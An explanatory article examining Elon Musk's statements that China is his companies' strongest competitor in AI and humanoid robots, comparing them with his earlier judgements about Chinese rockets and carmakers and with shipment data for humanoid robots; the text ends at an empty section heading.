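# Elon Musk's claim that China is the biggest rival in AI and robotics

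## What Musk said about China, and when

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has said more than once that his most serious competition comes, or will come, from China. The best-known version dates from August 2026, when a news site reported in a headline that he had called China "by far" the biggest rival in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. The site had combined two separate statements. In January, Musk spoke about humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in the same places and use the same tools. In August, he wrote one sentence about AI. Whether he was right depends on which statement is being assessed and whether he meant a rival to his companies or to his country.

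Three of Musk's businesses are relevant to the claim. Tesla sells electric cars, batteries for power grids, and software that drives a car while its owner supervises. Cars still bring in most of its revenue, which fell about 3 percent in 2025 to $94.83 billion, according to the German broadcaster DW. Tesla does not yet sell its humanoid robot, Optimus. SpaceX launches rockets and sells internet access through its Starlink satellites. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok AI models. SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Money and products already move between the three. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Tesla was investing $2 billion in xAI, and Tesla's finance chief told investors the same day that Tesla's cars were using Grok.

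### The post of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 the private Chinese company LandSpace launched its Zhuque-3 rocket and landed the first stage on legs, which no Chinese company had done before. The technology commentator Brian Roemmele reposted on X a 2011 message in which Musk predicted that China would be SpaceX's last real rival in rockets. Musk replied: "China is also by far the strongest competitor in AI." The English wording comes from Webull's syndicated news item *Elon Musk Says China Is ‘By Far’ Strongest AI Competitor*. In the reply, Musk gave no reasons and did not mention robots or name any company.

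The date of Musk's reply depends on where one reads it. *全球首富马斯克：在AI领域，中国是迄今最强竞争对手* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), dates Roemmele's post to 19 August and Musk's reply to the 20th. Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York in summer, so a reply sent on the evening of the 19th in America would carry the later date in China.

### The earnings call of January 2026

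The robotics part of the claim comes from a different occasion, a question-and-answer session on Tesla's annual results, which the company scheduled for Wednesday 28 January at 4:30 p.m. Texas time (Tesla, 2026). Near the end, George Gianarikas, an analyst at the investment bank Canaccord, asked about the surge of start-ups, particularly Chinese ones, entering the humanoid market. He wanted to know what would keep Tesla ahead of them and how Optimus would differ.

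Two transcripts of Tesla's Q4 2025 earnings call agree on Musk's answer: StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, which prints the English with a Chinese translation, and a less tidy one from VectorShift. In both, Musk says that "by far the biggest competition for humanoid robots will be from China" and gives two reasons. The first is that China is "incredibly good at scaling manufacturing", meaning going from a working product to making it in very large numbers. The second is that China is good at AI, which he inferred from the models its developers give away. He called these models "actually quite good" and said they keep getting better. He started to describe them as "open source" but dropped the phrase. The usual term is "open-weight", which means the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them.

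He went on to say that Tesla knew of no significant competitor outside China, and that people outside China tend to underestimate it. (VectorShift has him calling China "an ass kicker", which StatementDog leaves out.)

Musk then said, in a half of the answer that headlines mostly left out, that he expected Optimus to be much more capable than any robot he knew of under development in China. He expected it to lead in real-world intelligence and in dexterity, especially in the design of the hand, which he considers the hardest part of the robot. He listed three things that make humanoid robots difficult: the hand, AI that can handle the physical world, and production at scale. He thought Tesla was the only company with all three.

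This fits poorly with his opening remarks, in which he praised China for scaling production, something Tesla had not yet done with a robot. Earlier on the same call, according to VectorShift's transcript, he described Optimus as "still in the R&D phase". It had tried some basic tasks in Tesla's factories but did no material work there, and he expected no significant production until probably the end of 2026. So nearly everything he said about the contest in January was a forecast. He predicted that Chinese firms would be the toughest competition and that Optimus would be the better robot.

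Press reports sometimes change Musk's wording, even inside quotation marks. The wording in Barchart, a financial site, matches the transcripts. EVMagz has Musk praising "excellent free models", a warmer phrase than the one he used. Gasgoo's *Musk Says China Has Become the Biggest Competitor* has him saying that Optimus is already more capable than any known Chinese humanoid, when he had predicted that it would be. The article also presents Tesla's plan to spend over $20 billion in 2026, and Musk's wish for a Tesla chip factory, as a counteroffensive against Chinese robot makers. In the transcripts, Musk instead justified the factory by saying that Tesla's suppliers could not make enough chips for it three or four years out, and that a geopolitical crisis might cut off its supply.

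### One headline from two statements

On 20 August, within a day or so of the post, International Business Times published George Anton's article *Elon Musk Calls China 'By Far' the Biggest AI and Robotics Rival* (2026). Anton writes in the first sentence that Musk has "once again" singled out China as his companies' most formidable competitor in AI and robotics. He then cites the January call as evidence, in wording that matches neither transcript.

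Musk never made the headline's combined claim that, as of August, China is the biggest rival in both fields because of its manufacturing scale and its AI. His two statements are easy to merge because he said "by far" about China both times. But his argument about manufacturing scale concerned robots. In August he gave no argument about AI itself, and in January he mentioned Chinese models only as one reason Chinese robots would be hard to beat.

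### Whose competitor?

In January, Musk said that China would be "the toughest competition for Tesla". In his August post, he didn't specify whose rival China was, and journalists interpreted the post differently.

Three Chinese reports appeared within about a day of one another. 环球时报's *中国重大突破！马斯克发声* (2026), from the Chinese-language Global Times, translated the post as a remark about the field of AI and named no company. IT之家 opened its report by saying that China is the strongest competitor of SpaceXAI, although its own translation of the post names no company either. A day later, 环球网's *马斯克：AI领域中国是SpaceX AI迄今最强竞争对手* (2026), from the Global Times' sister website, put SpaceXAI in the headline. All three mistranslated "by far" with words that mean "currently" or "up to now", which turns a claim about the size of a gap into one about time. Webull's item described the 2011 prediction as one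 about SpaceX's rival, but treated the new post as a remark about the United States and China rather than SpaceXAI, and gave national figures for models and investment.

The case for the company reading rests on the word "also". Musk was replying to his own old message about who could still beat SpaceX. In that context, saying that China is *also* the strongest competitor in AI most naturally means that it is the strongest competitor of SpaceX, which owned an AI developer by August 2026.

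About six weeks earlier, in early July, Musk had conceded that he had misjudged Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *I was clearly wrong* (2026). "They are obviously currently the leader in AI", he wrote, adding that no other company had released a model as good. Anthropic competes directly with SpaceXAI, so if it led the field in July, it is hard to see how China could be SpaceXAI's strongest competitor "by far" in August.

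The two posts do fit together if Musk meant countries, because Anthropic is then on the American side. They can also fit if he was adding up all Chinese developers and setting the total against any single American firm, or if he was thinking of the long run, as he had been about rockets in 2011. Ten words cannot settle it. The sensible course is to split what he said into claims that evidence can reach:

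- Chinese makers are Tesla's biggest competition in humanoid robots, by a wide margin. This depends on who can build useful robots in large numbers, and on whether makers elsewhere are really as far behind as Musk believes.
- Chinese developers are SpaceXAI's strongest competitors in AI. The comparison has to include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and not just Grok and the Chinese models.
- China is the strongest competitor of the United States in AI. In its modest form this means only that no other country comes close to China's second place. In its bolder form it means that China could take the lead.

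A person could accept the modest version of the last claim and reject all the others on the list, a possibility the headline doesn't account for.

### Other remarks, in order

The two statements belong to a longer series, and Musk's emphasis shifts from one to the next.

- **22 April 2025.** On a Tesla earnings call he says no company in any country can match Tesla in humanoid robots, but worries about Chinese firms taking places two to ten, as Fortune (2025) reported.
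- **November 2025.** He calls a new humanoid from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng "not bad" and predicts that Tesla and Chinese companies will dominate the market, according to EVMagz.
- **28 January 2026.** He names China as by far the biggest competition in humanoid robots.
- **Early July 2026.** He names Anthropic as the current leader in AI.
- **19 or 20 August 2026.** He calls China by far the strongest competitor in AI.
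- **September 2026.** On *Verdict*, the podcast of the American senator Ted Cruz, he discusses what could decide the AI race between the two countries, as covered in The News International's *Elon Musk says one factor could decide who wins AI race* (2026).
- **3 December 2026.** He tells Tesla's shareholders that the only companies he knows of that can compete with Tesla in manufacturing scale are Chinese, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克谈机器人竞争最大对手* (2026).

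Musk has been fairly consistent about robots. In April 2025 he ranked Tesla first and Chinese companies behind it, and he said much the same in January and December 2026. His statements on record about AI are fewer and harder to reconcile, mostly because of the July post.

### What Musk stands to gain

Musk has money at stake in how people see this contest, and his interests do not all pull the same way.

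Musk has some business reasons to be polite about China. Tesla makes and sells cars there, and it needs permission from Chinese regulators to offer its full driver-assistance software. 刘 (2026) reported in *特斯拉股东大会* that Musk hoped to get that permission in December 2026. In January he had expected it by February. Tesla charges Chinese buyers 64,000 yuan for the package, so it loses sales while it waits. In December, Musk said that all his rivals in large-scale robot production were Chinese, but he added that he did not mean this as opposition to China, and he praised the respect that manufacturing enjoys there.

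Musk also has interests related to shareholders. Tesla's profit fell by 46 percent in 2025, to $3.8 billion, while Chinese carmakers such as BYD competed with it by selling newer and often cheaper models. Musk has responded by asking investors to value Tesla for what it may become. Tesla is ending the Model S and Model X and will use the freed factory space to build its Optimus robot. According to 东方财富网's *FSD入华、与SpaceX合并进展、机器人量产，马斯克在股东大会回应一切* (2026), he guessed at the December meeting that the robot could one day bring in about 80 percent of Tesla's revenue. Barchart reports that he has also said Optimus could add $25 trillion to the company's market value, which is roughly fifteen times the $1.68 trillion or so that Tesla was worth on the day of the meeting.

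Musk's own pay also depends on Tesla's market value and on operating targets. These determine how much he receives of a share award with an accounting value of about $132 billion, the largest part of the pay package that Tesla disclosed for 2025.

SpaceX also has public shareholders, and some observers doubt that its AI business is worth the expense. In *Musk Loses The AI Race*, a column for the financial site 24/7 Wall St., McIntyre (2026) suggested that Musk's AI ambitions might be hurting both the rocket business and Starlink. Tesla and SpaceX are discussing a possible merger, though they had no agreement in December.

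Saying "China is the only serious rival" is convenient for someone in this position. It flatters a government whose approval Tesla wants, and it suggests to investors that Tesla is their only choice outside China. But an executive who tells shareholders on an earnings call that the best manufacturers in the world will compete with his most promising product also gives them a reason to sell, particularly when companies from the same country have already taken customers from his car business.

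The motives just described don't show whether Musk's claim is true, because he would have them whether Chinese firms were about to outbuild Tesla in robots or were years behind. The number of robots a factory ships and a model's score on a test also don't depend on who cites them.

Where there is no other evidence, how far to trust Musk's statements depends partly on his interests. When he praises Chinese manufacturing, he concedes a strength to a competitor, but when he predicts that Optimus will outclass every Chinese robot, he is promoting a product he hopes to sell. He also has a history of overpromising on timelines, as Michigan Public (2026) noted, and jokes about it himself. In January he expected significant Optimus production by about the end of 2026, but by December he was telling shareholders to expect it around the fourth quarter of 2027.

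## Rockets and electric cars: Musk's earlier judgements of Chinese rivals

The message that prompted Musk's August post was almost fifteen years old. 环球时报 dates it to 30 December 2011, when SpaceX had flown its Falcon 9 rocket only twice and had never recovered one intact. Musk claimed that SpaceX had Boeing, Lockheed, Europe and Russia "near checkmate in rocket technology", and added, "End game is all about China." In a follow-up, which Webull paraphrases, he argued that existing rockets, including SpaceX's own, would remain inadequate until they were fully reusable.

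Also in 2011, Musk laughed at the Chinese carmaker BYD in a television interview. BYD later outsold Tesla, so he identified one Chinese rival long in advance that year but missed another.

### Why the first stage matters

A typical rocket reaches orbit in two stages. The first stage, or booster, carries most of the engines and fuel. It lifts the rocket through the thickest part of the atmosphere, drops off after two or three minutes and, on most rockets, falls and is destroyed. According to LandSpace's own figures, reported by Chu (2026) in *All 9 recovered engines from China’s Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*, the first stage makes up about 70 percent of the cost of building the company's rocket, while fuel makes up only 1 to 3 percent of the cost of a launch.

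To estimate roughly what reuse could save, suppose a new rocket costs 100, of which 70 is the booster. If the booster flies twice, the hardware for each launch costs 65, with 30 for a new upper stage and 35 for half the booster. That falls to 37 with ten flights and about 34 with twenty. It cannot fall below 30 while the company throws the upper stage away, which is why Musk's follow-up insisted on *full* reusability. Real savings are smaller because a used booster needs inspection and repair, and because its landing gear and the fuel reserved for landing reduce the cargo it can lift. LandSpace's target is a launch price below 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) per kilogram.

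### Two boosters recovered, none flown again

China first recovered a rocket booster on 10 July 2026, on the maiden flight of the state-built Long March 10B. Ars Technica's *China recovered its first reusable rocket* (2026) reports that about ten minutes after liftoff from the island of Hainan, the booster steered itself into a frame on a ship, where a grid of taut cables caught it. Hooks on the booster grab the cables, so it doesn't need legs, which saves weight.

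LandSpace's Zhuque-3 followed on 19 August with a landing on legs. On its first attempt, in December 2025, the booster had exploded near the pad. This time it touched down nearly eight minutes after liftoff, although Spaceflight Now noted that video clips showed a fire at its base afterwards. At least one of the four legs was damaged, according to Nexithon Technologies' *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days* (2026). The recovery team then deliberately toppled the booster before it could fall by itself, which damaged the fuel tanks but protected the engines.

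LandSpace took the nine engines apart, tested them on the ground and announced on 20 November that all nine were fit to fly again. Chu reports that a test firing lasted about 185 seconds and that engineers had replaced or tightened some fasteners. This is real progress, though the assessment is the company's own and covers the engines, not the whole booster. One set of nine engines also provides little evidence of how long such parts last. Nexithon Technologies points out that certifying used hardware is largely a statistical problem, because engineers have to fly, recover and inspect the same parts many times to determine their lifespan.

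SpaceX has been collecting such data for a decade. It first landed a booster in December 2015 and first reflew one in March 2017. The comparison now looks like this:

| | SpaceX's Falcon rockets | All Chinese rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital launches in 2025 | 165 | about 90 |
| Orbital launches in 2026, to 5 December | 130 | 89 |
| Boosters landed or caught, all years | more than 680 | 2 |
| Most flights by one booster | 37 | 1 |

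The launch figure makes China look slightly stronger than it is. ChinaTechNews' *China Prepares Massive Rocket Launch Surge as Commercial Space Sector Accelerates* (2026) credited the country with all of the world's net growth in launches in the first half of 2026, when it made 44, up 26 percent on a year earlier. But it made only 45 more in the next five months, roughly matching its 2025 total. The ratio of SpaceX's launches to China's fell mainly because SpaceX launched less often. SpaceX also remains far ahead in the weight it can put into orbit. Its rockets carried 81 percent of the world's payload in 2025, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026).

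### How far the 2011 prediction has come true

Musk's judgement has held up well as a ranking of countries. Boeing and Lockheed, which launch through a joint venture, made six orbital flights in 2026 up to 5 December. Europe's Ariane made five and Russia made 17. Apart from the United States, no country launches nearly as often as China.

Musk deserves some credit for this, but perhaps less than his admirers give him. China was already launching about as many rockets a year as the United States in 2011, so it was not an obscure pick. The part of his message about SpaceX was bolder. The company had barely begun to fly, but he declared the established launch companies nearly beaten, and he was right about that too.

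Musk left out Blue Origin, the American company founded by Jeff Bezos. It landed a booster in November 2025, before any Chinese firm did, and reused one in 2026 on a mission that failed. That was its only launch of 2026, so it doesn't yet rival China in scale, but it is ahead of China in reusing boosters, the step that matters most for cost.

The "end game" hasn't arrived. China first recovered a rocket's first stage in July 2026, more than ten years after SpaceX did. If China takes as long as SpaceX did to go from first recovery to first reflight, it will refly a booster around October 2027. It may be quicker, since *the PRC achieves its first rocket first-stage recovery* (2026) predicted a reflight within months of July, although none had happened by early December. Meanwhile, SpaceX has moved on to Starship, a much larger rocket intended to be fully reusable, and in November it caught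 Starship's upper stage for the first time.

SpaceX and the Chinese launchers rarely bid for the same customer, because American export rules keep satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets. They compete more directly through the satellite networks they launch. SpaceX's Starlink passed 10,000 active satellites in 2026, according to Scientific American's *China’s long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*, and China wants comparable networks of its own. It needs cheap and frequent launches to build them, whether or not it wins foreign customers.

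### From laughing at BYD to losing to it

Musk's early judgement of Chinese carmakers was much worse. In the 2011 interview, a Bloomberg reporter brought up BYD as a competitor and mentioned that Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, owned a tenth of it. Musk couldn't stop laughing, as Fortune (2023) recounts. "Have you seen their car?" he asked. In the fuller quotation in CNBC's *Musk once laughed off BYD as a threat*, he called the technology weak and said BYD should concentrate on "making sure they don't die in China".

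He had a point about BYD's health, since its car sales and profits both fell that year. But he was wrong to judge it as a future competitor by the car it was selling then.

By 2021 he was calling Chinese carmakers the "most competitive in the world", according to International Business Times. When someone reposted the old clip in May 2023, he replied that it was from many years ago and that BYD's cars were "highly competitive these days". On an earnings call in January 2024, he said that without trade barriers, Chinese carmakers "will pretty much demolish most other car companies in the world" (Fortune, 2024).

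The figures below, from the companies' own sales reports, are for fully electric cars, in millions. They exclude BYD's plug-in hybrids, of which it sold about 2.3 million in 2025.

| Year | Tesla | BYD |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2021 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 2022 | 1.31 | 0.91 |
| 2023 | 1.81 | 1.57 |
| 2024 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| 2025 | 1.64 | 2.26 |

BYD first sold more electric cars than Tesla in the last quarter of 2023, and first did so over a full year in 2025. Tesla's sales in 2025 were still more than three times their 2020 level, but they had peaked in 2023. BYD's had grown seventeenfold since 2020.

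Several things drove the change, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. BYD started out in 1995 making rechargeable batteries and still makes its own cells, which are usually the most expensive part of an electric car. Its cells use iron and phosphate and need no nickel or cobalt. Electrek reported that Tesla began buying cells from BYD, the company Musk had laughed at. BYD also makes many of its other parts and buys most of the rest from nearby Chinese firms, which lets it change a design quickly and cheaply. Tesla's Shanghai factory uses the same network of suppliers, so this advantage comes as much from manufacturing in China as from BYD itself.

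Price competition in China also separated the stronger carmakers from the weaker ones. Dozens of makers competed for the same buyers, and Tesla helped start the price war with its own cuts. BYD could sell cars for less than any Tesla, and its small Seagull went on sale in 2023 for roughly $10,000. The Chinese government had already supported the industry with years of subsidies and tax breaks for buyers. The United States also offered support, and until September 2025 American buyers of many electric cars, including Teslas, could claim a federal tax credit of up to $7,500.

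Tariffs determine where Tesla faces this competition. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese-made electric cars to 100 percent in 2024. The same year, the European Union added tariffs of 17 percent for BYD and 7.8 percent for the cars Tesla ships from Shanghai, on top of its usual 10 percent. Musk's warning of January 2024 was conditional on no trade barriers, so it remains untested in the American market. But BYD passed Tesla in 2025 without selling passenger cars in the United States, which suggests that the tariff protected Tesla's sales at home but could do little for its position worldwide.

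### What the record says about his judgement

Since about 2021, Musk has judged Chinese industry well. He called Chinese carmakers the world's most competitive when BYD was selling only a third as many electric cars as Tesla, before sales figures made the strength of these companies obvious. Many Western executives would have preferred not to say so.

He has been less reliable about his own company's prospects. In November 2023, Fortune noted, he suggested that the world's ten largest carmakers could end up being Tesla and nine Chinese companies. He made nearly the same forecast for humanoid robots in April 2025. When he said in January 2024 that Chinese companies would demolish "most other" carmakers, he also gave no sign that he counted Tesla among them. Yet within two years BYD was selling over 600,000 more electric cars a year than Tesla.

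Given this record, the two parts of his January 2026 answer about robots are better judged separately. His view that Chinese makers will be the toughest competition resembles judgements he got right about rockets and, later, cars. He also expects Optimus to be the better robot, but similar confidence in his own company proved wrong in cars. It was justified in rockets, so the car business doesn't prove that he always overrates himself.

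This is also a small sample, made up of a few remarks that people remember because they turned out strikingly right or wrong. A fair assessment of Musk's record would have to include the many predictions that people have forgotten.

### Do robots and AI models behave like cars?

Much of what helped BYD would help a Chinese robot maker. A humanoid robot needs batteries, motors, power electronics and sensors, and Chinese factories already make all of these in bulk for cars. Robots should cost less to build as output rises. Competition in a crowded home market would lower prices and force out weak firms. Governments can also protect domestic makers with tariffs, as the United States has done with cars.

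The comparison with electric cars is weakest on demand. Buyers in 2020 already knew what a car was for, so BYD only had to offer a good one at a lower price. It is still unclear how much useful work a humanoid robot can do, and how reliably. A robot that drops one part in twenty isn't worth buying at any price, so Chinese skill in manufacturing will become decisive only after someone has built a useful one. If Musk is right about Optimus's hand and AI, Tesla could lead for some time even with low output. But if several companies solve those problems at about the same time, the competition will start to resemble the one Tesla lost to BYD.

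AI models are less like cars. Once a developer has trained a model, another copy costs almost nothing, and customs controls can't stop people from downloading it. Skill at mass production matters only indirectly, because training and running models requires chips and power stations. Price competition affects both industries, since Chinese developers give away models that compete with ones American companies charge for. But small differences in quality may matter more for models, because one slightly worse than the best may fail at the difficult tasks for which customers pay most, while a car slightly worse than a Tesla still gets its owner to work.

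Rockets may be a better precedent for AI than electric cars. In both rocketry and AI, a leader showed that something was possible, rivals knew roughly how it worked, and governments on both sides cared about more than profit. China still needed more than ten years to repeat SpaceX's first landing. Each attempt meant building a rocket and risking its loss, whereas an AI developer can study a competitor's published model the day it appears.

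## Humanoid robots: Tesla's Optimus and the Chinese makers

Chinese companies made about 19 of every 20 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Tesla hasn't sold any yet. On volume alone, Musk was right in January to call China the biggest competition. But most of those Chinese robots perform on stage, greet visitors, sit in university laboratories or record training data. Musk expects Optimus to overtake them by doing useful work with better hands and better AI. There is much less evidence about how well any company's robots can do that work than about how many have shipped.

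### Who ships the most

The lowest estimate for 2025 is about 13,000 robots, from the London consultancy Omdia, as China Daily (2026) reported. Counterpoint Research counted about 16,000 in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025 as Mass Production* (2026), and IDC counted more than 18,000 in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as in the first half of 2025.

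| Maker | 2025, Omdia | 2025, Counterpoint Research | January to June 2026, Counterpoint Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (China) | over 5,000 | about 5,100 | about 9,700 |
| Unitree (China) | 4,200 | about 4,300 | over 7,000 |
| Galbot (China) | no figure | not in top five | over 1,100 |
| UBTech (China) | 1,000 | over 800 | about 1,000 |
| Leju (China) | 150 to 500 | about 800 | 650 |
| Tesla (US) | 150 to 500 | just under 800 | not in top five |
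| Figure, Agility (US) | 150 to 500 each | not in top five | not in top five |

Counterpoint published market shares for 2025, so the middle column multiplies those shares by 16,000. Omdia's first figure for Unitree was probably too low, because by June Fortune (2026) was citing Omdia figures of more than 5,000 robots each for Unitree and AgiBot.

Other counts of shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the lowest, 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, as well as a Chinese trade alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's count of nearly 25,000. The highest figure comes from Zhang Feng, the head of a Chinese industry body, who put China's shipments above 40,000, according to *China's humanoid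 robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the word "humanoid", which can cover robots without legs and robots at very different prices. IDC has a category for wheeled humanoids, which have a torso and arms on a rolling base, and Galbot sells a wheeled two-armed robot for factories and warehouses. Counterpoint mentions a Chinese humanoid called Bumi that costs less than $1,600 and is designed for company and movement rather than work. Bumi would add as much to a total as an industrial robot that costs many times more.

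"Shipment" is also an imprecise term. Morgan Stanley's forecasts include only sales to outside customers and leave out prototypes, pre-order trials and robots that makers keep for themselves, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Counterpoint counted "installations" for 2025 and attributed nearly 5 percent of them to Tesla. Tesla had no outside customers, so those robots must have been its own, and its total for the year would be zero under Morgan Stanley's definition.

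China's share hardly depends on any of this. IDC put it at 95 percent for the first half of 2026 and Zhang at 97, while TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports the same result from the lowest total. China kept its lead in the third quarter. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 robots for that quarter, bringing the year's total to over 38,000, and the five largest makers were all Chinese. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) attributes about 75 percent of the third-quarter total to AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, but warns that many such estimates rely on numbers the companies supply.

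In April 2025 Musk ranked Tesla first, with Chinese firms behind it. In Counterpoint's 2025 ranking by output, the only ranking that anyone can check, Chinese firms took the first four places and Tesla came fifth. This contradicts Musk's order on output but doesn't refute his overall ranking, which was based as much on quality and prospects.

Xpeng, the Chinese carmaker whose humanoid Musk called "not bad", isn't among the leaders by volume. Its robot, IRON, walked so smoothly at its unveiling in November 2025 that viewers suspected a person was inside, and the company cut open the robot's leg covering on stage to prove otherwise. Xpeng planned to begin mass production by the end of 2026. Like Tesla, it builds cars, batteries and driving software, so it may turn out to be a closer match than the start-ups that currently ship most of the robots.

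### What buyers do with them

More than 60 percent of the humanoids that Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. About 19 percent served customers or guided visitors. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots counted worldwide.

Sales of robots used to produce training data make demand look healthier than it is. A person steers a robot hundreds of times through a task such as folding a shirt, and a developer trains an AI model on the recordings. Leju has supplied robots to several centres that do this. These sales are real, but the buyers are still using the robots to find out how to make robots useful.

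Even the 4,000 figure overstates how many humanoids do paid factory work, because a factory may buy one for a trial. Some humanoids are past the trial stage. AgiBot has groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and at the car-parts supplier Joyson. Galbot has tested a robot on the lines of the battery maker CATL. UBTech, which sells mainly to factories, raised its 2026 target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

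TechNode reports a very different split, with over 70 percent of shipments going to industrial and commercial uses. Both can be right if "commercial" includes shops and rented performers, which Counterpoint classes as service or entertainment. IDC's figures for 2025 are closer to Counterpoint's, since more than 85 percent of that year's robots went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Factory use has increased since then, but most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

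Robots that perform for entertainment still bring in money. AgiBot's revenue in the first half of 2026 was close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million), according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 for each humanoid it shipped. Unitree, which also makes four-legged robots, earned a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in the first nine months. These sales pay for engineers and give suppliers a reason to expand, and makers learn from robots that break while customers are using them. It is uncertain how much of this experience carries over to heavy factory work, since a small robot that performs on stage needs only very simple hands.

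### Tesla's plans and its record

At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, a shareholder asked whether American robot companies could scale up and compete with Tesla. Musk replied that he had not yet seen a company outside China that could mass-produce humanoids, though he didn't rule out one doing so later. According to 凤凰网, he also said that producing Optimus at scale is at least ten times as hard as designing a prototype, and perhaps a hundred times as hard in places.

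His reasons are fairly convincing. An engineer can restart a prototype when it freezes, but a product has to run unattended for months. Most of the parts in Optimus are new designs, so Tesla must either make them or help a supplier learn to. One shareholder pointed out that a million robots would need about 14 million harmonic reducers, six times what the world now makes (中华网, *马斯克惊叹中国机器人量产能力*, 2026). These compact gears turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement. Musk accepted that this was difficult. Tesla is building its own production machinery, and he claimed that some of its new methods for making gears are more than ten times as efficient as existing ones (财联社, *特斯拉股东会实录*, 2026).

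AgiBot agrees with Musk about the difficulty. In October, after building 20,000 robots, it told the Global Times that making a working prototype, designing a robot for mass production, and setting up the supply and maintenance systems behind it are separate problems.

Tesla has started up a production line at its Fremont factory in California and is building a larger plant in Austin, Texas. The Fremont line's eventual target is a million robots a year, but Musk did not present this as a delivery figure for 2027. He expects to be producing a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and to start delivering it to other companies around the end of that year, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The first customers would use the robots for dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs.

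Musk has set such dates before. The two dates from 2024 in the table below come from Morris (2024), the plan for 10,000 robots from Fortune (2025), and the later targets from Sun (2025), *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target*.

| When | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | At work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, deliveries to other companies in 2025 | No useful factory work by January 2026, no outside deliveries by December 2026 |
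| July 2024 | Useful robots in low production for Tesla in 2025, high production for others in 2026 | Missed both |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots in 2025 | At most about 1,000 |
| During 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | Missed the first; no published output for 2026 |
| October 2025 | Start of mass production by the end of 2026 | Line started in October 2026, production at scale now due in late 2027 |

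Nobody outside Tesla knows exactly how many robots it made in 2025. Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025) cites sources of the technology publication The Information, who said Tesla had built only a few hundred nearly eight months into the year. Two people in the supply chain told Fast Company Middle East that Tesla had bought parts for 1,200 and built close to 1,000 before it stopped. When Musk announced the plan for 10,000, he said Tesla would probably not achieve it.

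Musk's expected date for delivering Optimus to other companies has slipped by about two years. In April 2024 he expected deliveries within 20 months, but in December 2026 he still expected them to be about 12 months away. In July 2026 he described Optimus as the hardest product to industrialise in Tesla's history, according to Golberg (2026), in *Elon Musk admet qu'Optimus est le produit le plus dur à fabriquer*.

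In October, Tesla's Fremont line produced the first Optimus robots that the company considers good enough to sell. But its report to investors left the entry for Optimus capacity blank and gave no figures for output, orders or sales revenue, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). On the call that followed, Musk said Tesla was at least another year away from making 20,000 robots a week, the rate needed for a million a year. He added that Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest of them limits how fast the whole line can run.

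### Why hands are hard

Musk's confidence in Optimus depends heavily on its hand, which Tesla's managers still described in October as the most difficult part of the hardware. The British technology site Verdict reported that dexterity was already a serious problem in 2025, the year programme head Milan Kovac left.

Muscles in the forearm provide most of the strength of a human grip by pulling on the fingers through tendons. Tesla adopted a similar layout. The hand it showed in late 2024 can move in 22 independent ways, and its actuators (each a unit of motor, gears or screw, and sensors) sit mainly in the forearm. This keeps the fingers slim, but the many small motors heat up in the narrow space, and the fine parts connecting them to the fingers stretch and wear.

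The hand also has to be durable. Musk pointed out in December that a human hand heals itself. A robot that picks up one part every ten seconds for 20 hours a day closes its hand about 2.6 million times a year. If each joint has a 99 percent chance of surviving a month, and joints fail independently, then with 22 joints in each of two hands, the chance that they all survive is 0.99 to the power of 44, or about 64 percent. More than a third of the robots would therefore need repairs every month.

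Controlling the hand is a separate problem. Fingers hide an object as they close on it, so the robot has to feel whether the object is slipping or bending. Developers can teach a robot to walk largely in simulation, because the physics of feet on a floor is fairly simple. Simulators are much worse at modeling cables, cloth and greasy metal, so to learn to handle these, the robot needs practice or recordings from the real world.

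In October, Musk said that Tesla lacks training data for Optimus and needs 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising in what he calls an Optimus Academy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*). This weakens the usual argument for Tesla's lead in real-world AI, which starts from its cars. Millions of Tesla drivers produce examples of good and bad driving at no cost to the company, but those examples don't show a robot how to fit a connector into a socket. Tesla's computers, chips and experience with video should still help, but it has to collect data on hand movements from scratch.

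Chinese developers started collecting robot data earlier. IDC says China has built up tens of thousands of hours of it, and by September AgiBot alone had made as many robots as Musk wants for the whole academy. But robots used mainly for dancing add little to this data, and the number of hours recorded doesn't measure how good the resulting model is.

### What anyone has measured

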